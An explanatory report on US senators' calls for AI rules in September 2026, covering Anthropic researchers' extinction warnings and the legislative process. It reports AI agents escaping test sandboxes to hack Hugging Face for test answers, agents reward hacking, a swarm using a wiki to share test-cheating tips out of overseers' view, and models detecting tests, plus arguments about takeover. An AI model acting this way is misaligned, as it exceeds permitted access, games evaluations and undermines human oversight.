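# US senators' calls for AI rules after the Anthropic researchers' warnings of September 2026

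## The Senate and the AI incidents of summer 2026

In September 2026 senators of both parties called for federal rules on the most advanced artificial intelligence. The immediate cause was public warnings from researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, and said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at the company, publicly agreed. Tuoi Tre News' *More US lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026), a Reuters story, reported the alarm in Washington alongside earlier cases in which AI systems had broken into outside computers. Members of Congress had been asking companies about those cases since July. In September the country still had no federal statute on the safety of advanced AI models, and an election was eight weeks away.

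### Terms

Frontier models are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and only a few well-funded laboratories build them. In the summer of 2026 they included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Companies often run such a model as an agent, which means they give it a goal and some tools, such as a web browser, and let it work through many steps by itself.

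Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all mental tasks. Such a system would outdo the best chemists, lawyers and military planners at their own work, whereas a chess program that beats every grandmaster can only play chess. One route to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs, trains and tests a more capable successor, which then does the same, with little or no human work. OpenAI had already raised the idea in its lobbying. In a policy agenda of 3 June, it asked for a federal framework that would give priority to monitoring progress towards recursive self-improvement (OpenAI, 2026).

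Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described a clear case of misalignment that OpenAI found in its own training runs. An agent assigned to recreate a program exploited a security flaw to reach the original, copied the answer, and received a positive reward for finishing the task. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so rewards like this can teach a model to cheat.

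Loss of control is more serious than misalignment. It occurs when an AI system acts against human intent in ways that people cannot promptly stop or reverse, for example by copying itself onto computers its developer cannot reach. A model can be misaligned without loss of control if an engineer notices and switches it off.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The test measured how well models can attack computers. In its disclosure of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had weakened the models' usual refusals and left its production safeguards off to see the most they could do. The models were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, but they found a way out to the open internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test,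 and broke in to get them. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the break-in, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest.

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent had compromised its infrastructure. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agent had used OpenAI models. A Fortune timeline published on 29 July dated the attack from 9 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). The agents took about 17,600 actions in that time, and Hugging Face said most of them led nowhere.

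Later disclosures were more damaging to OpenAI. Fortune (2026), covering a talk that two OpenAI employees gave at a security conference in August, traced the breach to 7 May, when the company was testing an unreleased model internally. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report admitting it had missed several warnings. A team inside the company had seen an agent reach the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. The staff on call that day decided the test did not need to stop. The agents went on to download four private code repositories from Hugging Face, enter accounts at other services, and break into parts of OpenAI's own network.

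The incident was a loss of control only in a limited sense. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal, which falls short of a bid for power. Because safeguards were missing, the episode is also a poor guide to how the same models behave when the public uses them. But laboratories try out their strongest unreleased systems in this kind of test, often without safeguards, and here the people in charge had weeks of warning and let the agents continue. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that models of theirs had also hacked real systems during testing before release.

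Congress reacted within days. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported on 23 July that House members had proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let federal authorities halt AI models. Six House members from both parties proposed a second bill, which would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo independent testing or auditing. On 3 August, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee jointly asked OpenAI for a briefing, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). A week later, 29 House Democrats pressed OpenAI for an explanation, and the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic called for congressional hearings, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press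 Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into the breach, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported.

### The wiki incident

On 4 September Reuters reported another case, which OpenAI acknowledged the next day. Earlier in the year, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki that any visitor could edit and used it as a message board. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents spent about two months there and swapped tips on how to cheat in tests OpenAI was giving them. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of posts at roughly 18,000.

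Hardly anyone was using the site, and the damage was small compared with the Hugging Face breach, but lawmakers were angry that OpenAI had stayed silent about the takeover. Satter (2026) reported in *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’ and need for more transparency* that OpenAI officials had learned of it weeks before and kept it to themselves while they dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet; OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so. Representative Pat Ryan, a New York Democrat, said that he and a colleague had written to OpenAI after the July breach to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer.

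OpenAI defended itself by saying that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment found during training or testing, and promised to publish its own framework within weeks. The timing was awkward because the company was then releasing a new model, GPT-6 Astra, whose written reasoning, according to OpenAI's own evaluation, revealed much less about possible misbehaviour.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious within two. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. No US law required OpenAI to notify the federal government.

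### What the law required on 1 September 2026

Federal law imposed very few requirements specifically on frontier developers. It did not require them to test a model before release, publish a safety plan or report an incident. On 3 August, the law firm Steptoe's selective tracker of AI bills in Congress listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI fakes (Steptoe, 2026). General law still applied; for example, breaking into a computer is a federal crime whatever tool the intruder uses.

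The main federal instrument was Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Donald Trump had signed on 2 June. It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order concerned models with advanced hacking and cyber defence abilities, and left the director of the National Security Agency to decide which ones qualified. One clause barred reading the section on this framework as authorising compulsory licensing or preclearance of new models.

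The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed to weaknesses in this design: a major developer could decline to take part, the government could define the covered models too narrowly, or 30 days could be too short to find the danger. Outside the order, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office in the Commerce Department, also had voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study of state and foreign rules by the think tank CSIS.

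The government could still act forcefully when it chose to. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the order on 30 June, after eighteen days of private negotiation. Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly, reviewed the episode in a letter to the administration on 3 August (U.S. Senate, 2026). They also cited the OpenAI breach and wrote that the government "cannot be passive" as such capabilities emerge.

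The senators feared the models, and they also feared that sudden, unexplained restrictions would drive customers to Chinese competitors. They noted that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to investigate the break-in because the refusals built into American models got in the way. They proposed a statutory framework with published standards and a way for companies to appeal. This was five weeks before Coxon resigned, so at least some senators were asking for legislation well before the warnings from Anthropic.

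The states had moved first:

- California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, makes large frontier developers publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents to the state.
- New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents.
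- Illinois's SB 315, which had passed the legislature and was awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the three in June, adds a duty that the other two lack, evaluation by an outside party.

These laws are meant to address catastrophes, which the state bills in the CSIS study define as causing many deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. A hijacked wiki falls far below those thresholds. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not have covered the OpenAI incidents at all. There was already a dispute over preemption, meaning whether a federal law should displace the state ones.

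### How a bill becomes law, and the time left in 2026

A Senate bill normally goes to the committee that handles its subject. For much of AI policy, that is the Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. The chair decides whether to hold a markup, the meeting where members amend the bill and vote on sending it to the full Senate, and many bills never get one.

A bill that clears committee needs time on the Senate floor, which the majority leader controls. Senators may debate it almost without limit, and ending debate takes 60 of the 100 votes. Passage requires only a simple majority, but a bill without the 60 votes usually never reaches a final vote. For this reason, Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, called cooperation across party lines a crucial first step. The 2024 elections had given Republicans 53 seats, so even with every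 Republican in favor, a contested AI bill would have needed seven votes from outside the party.

A senator can try to avoid the Senate's slower regular process by asking for unanimous consent to pass a bill immediately, without a recorded vote. The bill passes, sometimes in under a minute, unless a senator objects. A single objection blocks the request, and the objector need not persuade anyone else or give a reason. The bill survives, but its sponsors must return to the regular process. Sponsors sometimes make the request knowing that it will fail, because it forces an opponent to object in public.

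The House of Representatives must pass the same text by a simple majority. In 2026 Republicans narrowly held that chamber too, and Speaker Mike Johnson largely decided what came to a vote. The bill then goes to the president, who can sign or veto it, and a two-thirds vote in each chamber can override a veto. The president was Trump, whose own order had avoided compulsory licensing three months earlier.

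The calendar was the other obstacle. The House was in recess the week Coxon resigned and due back the following week. It would then leave again for about six weeks, until after the 3 November election, and Johnson signalled that it would not act on AI before it left. After the election, the old Congress could sit in a lame-duck session, with defeated and retiring members still voting, until 3 January 2027 at the latest. Any bill that has not become law when a Congress ends lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it and start again from committee.

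## What the Anthropic researchers said

Jacob Coxon, aged 27, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text from a vast body of writing. He had done this work for three years, mostly at OpenAI. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months, and that employees there must stay for six before they own any of their shares. He therefore left with no Anthropic equity, though he still had some in OpenAI. Hajdari (2026), in *A gamble with our lives*, reported that Coxon was quitting the industry.

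### The resignation thread

Coxon announced his departure in seven posts on X on the evening of 8 September. The first accused both of his former employers of acting irresponsibly and "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In a passage quoted by the Associated Press (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*), he wrote that the systems he expected soon would be able to "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who choose sensible-sounding words for the press express fear in private.

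Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reported that Coxon criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. He said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand the stakes well but race to build the technology anyway because they trust nobody else to do so responsibly. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he considers the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it and thinks private companies should not decide alone whether to build this technology. He did not call the safety work at either company fake. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes a post in which Coxon said a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He also urged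 researchers at the labs to speak up and "call for different conditions".

In interviews that week, Coxon said that people did not have to worry about AI wiping out the world yet, according to TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026). He told Axios that the word "doom" was "kind of silly", but also that models now routinely notice when someone is testing them, which makes tests harder to trust.

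### The colleagues who stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the same night. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote in a post that Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reproduces, adding that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the probability above 10% over the next ten years. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but conceded that it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to develop such a plan. He also described the risk from current models as low, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap*. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, which he said was "happening faster than we thought".

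Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that studies how people can oversee AI systems, posted five points in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly within a few years, and that the more senior they are, the more they worry. He said they continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think less responsible rivals would otherwise win. He also wrote that AI systems often misbehave severely, that no existing method can robustly align them, and that many staff "desperately want to slow down".

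Hubinger agreed with Coxon only in part. He endorsed the statement about what AI developers believe, added his own figure and volunteered that there was no plan. He did not repeat the charge that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly, and his remark that the company was trying its best reads as a defence against it. The posts make four independent claims: the builders of AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone; it could do so by 2030 or within ten years; the companies are racing and acting irresponsibly; and nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence.

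### What the builders believe

The three men are well placed to know what their colleagues think, and Hubinger and Marks were also describing their own views. A fourth Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Axios reporters wrote that dozens of people inside the AI companies had sounded increasingly spooked for months. According to paddo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for "extreme caution" in an essay a few days before the resignation.

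The July open letter that Marks referred to asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed it at first, and roughly 1,400 had signed by the time The Next Web published *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Someone could sign the letter without expecting extinction, so it is better evidence of widespread unease than of the belief that Coxon reported.

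Marks gave no figures for his remark about seniority. The people who work on safety at Anthropic are also far from a random sample of computer scientists. Marks took up the work because he hopes to make an extinction-level outcome less likely, and others with the same fear have the same reason to apply. Their agreement is good evidence of what people inside the company believe, but weaker evidence that those beliefs are correct, since many of them may have held the beliefs before they joined.

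### The size of the risk

Coxon and Hubinger made different forecasts. Coxon said AI "could" kill everyone "by the end of the decade", or by about 2030, but gave no probability. Hubinger's forecast covered ten years, to 2036. Some coverage combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date and reported a chance of more than 10% this decade, which neither man had stated.

Hubinger's figure is a personal probability, meaning that it expresses his own confidence. He considers extinction at least as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. He did not get the figure by counting past cases, because there are none, and he did not publish a model that produces it. Events can hardly prove him wrong either, since humanity's survival to 2036 would be compatible with a 10% estimate and even with a 50% one. Weather forecasters earn trust because it rains on about a tenth of the days when they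 give a 10% chance of rain, but nobody can build up such a record for human extinction.

The estimate still matters for policy, because the stakes are so large. With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction corresponds to 800 million expected deaths. A 0.1% chance corresponds to eight million. A legislator could think Hubinger wrong by a factor of a hundred and still want strict rules. The trouble with this reasoning is that it goes through for almost any number, including one that somebody has made up. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, approaches the point through a standard formula from risk analysis:

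R = H × E × V

Here R is the risk, H the probability of a hazard, E the value of what is exposed to it, and V the exposed thing's vulnerability to it. If E covers every human life from now on, the product will be enormous unless H or V is tiny. Benthall complains that the researchers name the hazard only as "AI", which is too vague for anyone to estimate H.

Nolan compares Hubinger's estimate with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent put the chance of AI advances causing human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI. Nolan calls the second figure close to Hubinger's, but the survey counted outcomes short of extinction and set no ten-year limit, so Hubinger is a good deal more pessimistic than the typical respondent was. Researchers' opinions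 may have shifted in the four years since.

Individual experts' estimates of the risk from AI change a lot. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who did much of the early work on neural networks, giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years. It also quotes him saying in April 2024 that he thought the existential risk was above 50%. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% seemed a not unreasonable estimate, The Next Web reported. Paul Christiano, formerly head of safety at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote the same week that rapid progress could bring a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The Next Web also noted that many serious researchers put the risk far lower than Hubinger does, some at effectively zero.

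There are general reasons to discount such forecasts. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research as showing that experts consistently overestimate dangers from their own field and that accuracy falls quickly as forecasts extend further ahead. Hubinger is an expert on this danger, and ten years is a long horizon. But it is unclear whether the 10% figure should be reduced to 5% or to 0.1%, and the arithmetic above suggests that even 0.1% would be serious. The Anthropic researchers' testimony therefore gives Congress a reason to investigate the risk but does little to help measure it.

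### How extinction would come about

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, accepted that AI brings serious risks of cyberattacks and disinformation, but said he knew of no realistic scenario in which it would kill all humans. Coxon did not describe one in his thread, and came closest when he mentioned systems that can hack anything and acquire power.

Others have set out the argument at length. Bensinger and colleagues wrote theirs for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years. It has four steps:

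1. AI progress will not stop at the human level, just as it did not in Go or in predicting protein structures.
2. A superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals.
3. With anything like current methods, the goals are very likely to be the wrong ones.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.

Proponents usually defend the last step by arguing that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so a system far more capable than people would have reason to push them aside. They decline to say how it would do this; an amateur playing a chess grandmaster can likewise be sure of losing without knowing which move will decide the game.

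This partly answers the objection, because it tells Benthall and Marcus what the hazard is supposed to be. But the conclusion needs all four steps to hold, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, given the ones before it, should give the conclusion about 41%, and someone who gives each step 40% should give it less than 3%. The summer's incidents bear mostly on the third step. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test, which is a small instance of a system pursuing the wrong goal by harmful means. The incidents are much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence is near.

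In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport disputes the first step of the researchers' argument. He argues that by talking about "AI" in general, they obscure the narrow kind of system that is causing the trouble. Millions of programmers use agents safely every day, he says, and the dangerous agents are those with hacking tools, a model without its usual refusals, few or no limits on their actions, and permission to run for days unsupervised. He says companies could stop building these tomorrow while losing almost no revenue. He also doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent, because their abilities are too uneven.

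Newport describes the Hugging Face breach well, but his category captures the problem less well. OpenAI caught an agent cheating in a training run by exploiting a security flaw, though the agent had been told only to recreate a program. Long unsupervised work is also much of what the companies hope to sell, and Newport offers no figures to support his claim that they could give it up cheaply. On superintelligence, he and Hubinger disagree about a factual question, how far these systems can go in improving their successors. Hubinger's view deserves somewhat more weight because he sees unreleased models and Newport does not, though having devoted his career to this danger may also make him too ready to see it.

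Newport wrongly writes that the researchers "declared that they have no interest in stopping". Marks said that many of them desperately want to slow down. One can reject the extinction forecast completely and still favour regulation, and Newport, despite his scorn, ends by suggesting that it may be Congress's turn to act.

### The charge of racing

Coxon gave the least evidence for his accusation of irresponsibility. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Emily Forlini of Fortune (2026) complained that his thread was vague and contained no proof, such as emails, screenshots, or examples of leaders who had ignored a warning. She quotes the journalist Ian Krietzberg, who said that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle on either OpenAI or Anthropic", because he disclosed nothing about their practices that was not already public. Forlini also faulted Coxon for proposing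 no remedy. This is a little unfair given his post about a temporary ban, though he did not say who should impose it or when it would end.

Coxon himself weakened the charge when he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that the company's fear of OpenAI and of China was sometimes excessive, and that it helped people at Anthropic justify pressing ahead. This criticism of strategy is much milder than "neither company is acting responsibly". The political scientist Ian Bremmer wrote that he was surprised Coxon could be so sure "after six weeks on the job" (Osterhout, 2026, *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*). Coxon's own figure is four months, which is still a short time in which to judge a company's conduct.

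Public events are better evidence of a race. Nolan reported that on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra on 28 August. That start date was two days after the company published its report on the warnings it had missed before the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web noted that Anthropic had withdrawn a unilateral commitment in February from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling catastrophic risk. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. But both had paused some tests after the summer's break-ins while they added monitoring.

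Hubinger's defence and Coxon's accusation are compatible, because a company can do its best within a race and still be irresponsible to take part in it. The two men differ over whether a careful developer improves things by taking part. Hubinger stayed, while Coxon came to think that the argument for staying was what kept the race going.

### The missing plan

Hubinger's admission that there is no plan deserves more weight than his 10% estimate of the chance of extinction. It describes the current state of his own work, which he knows better than almost anyone, and it embarrasses his employer. It would also hold if that estimate were wrong.

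Marks explained that engineers write ordinary software line by line, but can only nudge an AI system towards the behavior they want through training. To the extent that there is a plan, he wrote, it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment research to align their successors better than people can align today's models. Executives at both companies have expressed the same hope, according to Nolan. If people hand this work to a system with a flaw they haven't noticed, it may pass the flaw on to a successor that they are even less able to check.

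Anthropic has changed its explanation of its own incidents. In July the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during three tests that someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet, and it blamed operations more than alignment. In the week of Coxon's resignation it reported a fourth case and said that the faulty setups had made the break-ins possible, but that the models' biased reasoning and recklessness had led them to go ahead. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall interviewed specialists who see the same events as failures of computer security. Artem Dinaburg of the security firm Trail of Bits said that better security practice may be a more attainable place to start, while granting that alignment looks like the harder problem. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne was less reassuring, saying that ten thousand agents working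 together will eventually find a way in.

### Marketing and the official replies

Many critics suspected a sales pitch, because a warning that Anthropic's product might end the world implies that the product is very powerful, and heavy regulation could shut out smaller rivals. Coxon had already written in the thread that it was "not a marketing stunt", and he later said of his equity that he no longer had anything to gain from Anthropic's valuation. That is a strong answer in his case, and Forlini, otherwise critical, gave him credit for it. It does not apply to Hubinger and Marks, who still work for the company, which was weeks away from selling shares at a valuation of perhaps $2 trillion. The content of the posts is a better defence for them, since "We have no plan" is an odd thing to tell investors. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, responded by demanding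 that the share sale wait until someone had investigated Coxon's claims.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, rejected the warning at a defence conference that Thursday. He called it a "doom loop" and said that the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could mitigate the harms. The Next Web's report, which cites Bloomberg, includes no argument from him about how likely extinction is or how to align a superintelligence. Michael had a reason to be unsympathetic, because his department was in court against Anthropic over limits on military use of its models and had moved about 90% of its classified AI work elsewhere.

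Anthropic did not answer the Associated Press's request for comment on the resignation. In a statement to CNBC that did not contradict Coxon, Hubinger or Marks, a spokesperson said that the company had always been open about AI bringing "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks", that it builds models with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and that it was the first lab to publish a framework for mitigating catastrophic risks.

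### Why this warning spread

Researchers had been resigning with similar warnings for years. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, left in May 2024 amid disputes over safety. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI the same month, which said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", drew 6.1 million views, and that Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, drew about one million in two days. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in June over concerns like Coxon's, according to Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*. Coxon's first post passed 150 million views within days and had reached 169 million by 13 September.

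paddo credits the replies: earlier leavers met with silence from their former colleagues, whereas Hubinger confirmed Coxon's account and added a number. Forlini points to the Hugging Face breach, which had given the public a concrete picture of AI out of control. Lichtenberg stresses the growing hostility to the industry's data centres. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos poll, 64% of respondents said that building them rapidly was not a good thing. Planning helped too. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and television interviews followed.

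The bluntness of Coxon's message probably mattered a good deal, though no one can separate these causes with any confidence. The July letter offers a rough comparison. It also came after the breach and at a time of anger about data centres, and its signatories included Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, who were far more senior than Coxon, but it did not have the same effect. Its signatories asked for tools to pace development, while Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone by 2030 and gave up his shares. Sharma's letter had also been diffuse. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* quotes its reference to a "whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was one.

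Lichtenberg also cites work by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, regardless of the evidence. A cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so the 169 million views are no reason to believe Coxon over people who had said much the same to smaller audiences.

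## Which senators called for rules, and what prompted them

By 11 September, three days after Coxon's thread, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action on AI. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that most were Democrats and a handful were Republicans, and Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) described the same split. Reuters also judged the reaction broader than after earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff, because it included lawmakers who do not often argue forcefully about AI.

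These were the senators who drew the most coverage, with a remark that John Thune made in July for comparison:

| Date (2026) | Senator | Where | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | John Thune (R, South Dakota), majority leader | Remark to Reuters | None; he said he had been working on legislation "for quite a while" |
| 9 September | Bernie Sanders (I, Vermont) | Public statement | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in AI development |
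| 9 September | Josh Hawley (R, Missouri) | Letter to OpenAI | Answers and documents about the Hugging Face breach by 1 October |
| 9 September | Richard Blumenthal (D, Connecticut) | Letter to OpenAI | Answers by 24 September; compulsory independent audits |
| By 10 September | Ted Cruz (R, Texas) | X and the TV programme *The View* | A law on "catastrophic risks" |
| By 10 September | Amy Klobuchar (D, Minnesota) | Statement to Semafor | "Commonsense guardrails" backed by both parties |
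| By 10 September | Ruben Gallego (D, Arizona) | Letter to Senate leaders | A select committee on AI from January 2027 |
| By 10 September | Mark Kelly (D, Arizona) | X | That Washington "take this seriously" |
| By 10 September | Patty Murray (D, Washington) and Chris Murphy (D, Connecticut) | Public statements | New AI rules |
| 10 September | Chris Van Hollen (D, Maryland) | Request to OpenAI | Access for federal cybersecurity agencies to information about its models |
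| 14 September | Chris Coons (D, Delaware) | CNN | Action by Congress before a disaster |

Eleven senators spoke up in September: eight Democrats, two Republicans, and Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats. Although only two of the 53 Republicans spoke up, they could help a bill's chances more than several additional Democrats could, because Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee and Thune, his partner on a bill, controls the Senate floor.

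The senators wanted different things. Sanders, Cruz and Klobuchar had particular laws in mind, while Kelly and Coons asked for action without saying what it should be. Hawley and Van Hollen wanted information from a company. Among House members, the Florida Republican Anna Paulina Luna asked for a "special session on AI", while Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a "kill switch" bill that he and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran had introduced earlier. Moran urged "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking".

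### Replies to Coxon

Senator Gallego responded most directly to the Anthropic researchers. *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, published by his office, presents the proposed committee as a response to Coxon's resignation and to Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction. Gallego did not endorse the estimate. He wrote that Congress "does not need to resolve every disagreement among experts about timelines or probabilities" before it acts, and he gave as much space to the benefits of AI, including a forecast that it could add nearly $7 trillion to the world economy over ten years. His position is reasonable for a legislator who cannot check Hubinger's figure.

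Reuters also described statements by Kelly, Murray and Murphy as responses to Coxon's concerns. "Washington needs to wake up and take this seriously", Kelly wrote. Rozen, the Reuters reporter, noted that Kelly and Murphy had both emerged as possible candidates for president in 2028. Murray is the senior Democrat on the committee that allocates money to federal agencies.

Kelly already wanted Congress to regulate AI before Coxon's thread. He published a white paper, "AI for America", in September 2025, and later recommended it as a starting point for the Senate in a talk at the Brookings Institution, according to MeriTalk. He told the audience that the plan was meant to be "worker centric". In August 2026 he also signed the letter in which five Democratic senators asked the administration for a statutory framework for frontier models. Coxon's thread gave him an occasion to repeat the demand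 and a more frightening reason for it.

Coons, who had also signed the August letter, gave a different reason for acting in a CNN interview on 14 September. According to Raw Story's *'Cannot afford to miss this moment'* (2026), he pointed to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, who were all calling for safeguards. "I think that they are scared by their own inventions", he said. He called their agreement unprecedented and thought it should push Congress to act, whether or not people took it at face value. He also worried about electricity bills, water supplies and jobs, and said that Congress had failed to regulate social media in time.

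Coxon may have influenced Coons indirectly. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had told CNN the day before that he largely agreed with Coxon, his former employee. But Altman and Musk had their own reasons for speaking, and OpenAI had been lobbying for a federal framework since June.

### Bills already under way

Thune's remark in late July shows that he, Cruz and Klobuchar were working on their bill before Coxon was known outside Anthropic. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that the bill was "in-the-works" when Coxon resigned, and that AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on a draft its sponsors had not released.

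Gold reported that the warnings had "jolted awake" some lawmakers, and that sources considered this bill the only one with a chance before 2027. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, incorrectly credited those sources with saying that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill. Gold's article attributes no such statement to them.

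Coxon could still have affected how fast the sponsors moved, though the warnings are not a plausible cause of the bill itself. Klobuchar told Semafor that "it's clear we need to act now and not wait", and Gold's sources thought the bill might appear the following week. A senator who has spent months negotiating a bill will naturally release it when the public is paying attention.

Cruz is the more surprising sponsor. In October 2025, Roll Call (2025) described him as a strong supporter of the Trump administration's plan to remove "onerous regulation" of AI, and as still interested in a moratorium on state AI laws. By September 2026 he wanted a federal law, which he said on X would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Coxon had warned chiefly of systems that improve themselves and escape control. Cruz could worry about weapons and still think Coxon entirely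 mistaken, so his post is poor evidence that the Anthropic researchers had convinced him.

His committee did not seem to be treating AI as urgent either. Paul Williams, director of the Center for Public Enterprise, a think tank, complained that it had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months and was giving priority to a bill on college sports, according to Common Dreams.

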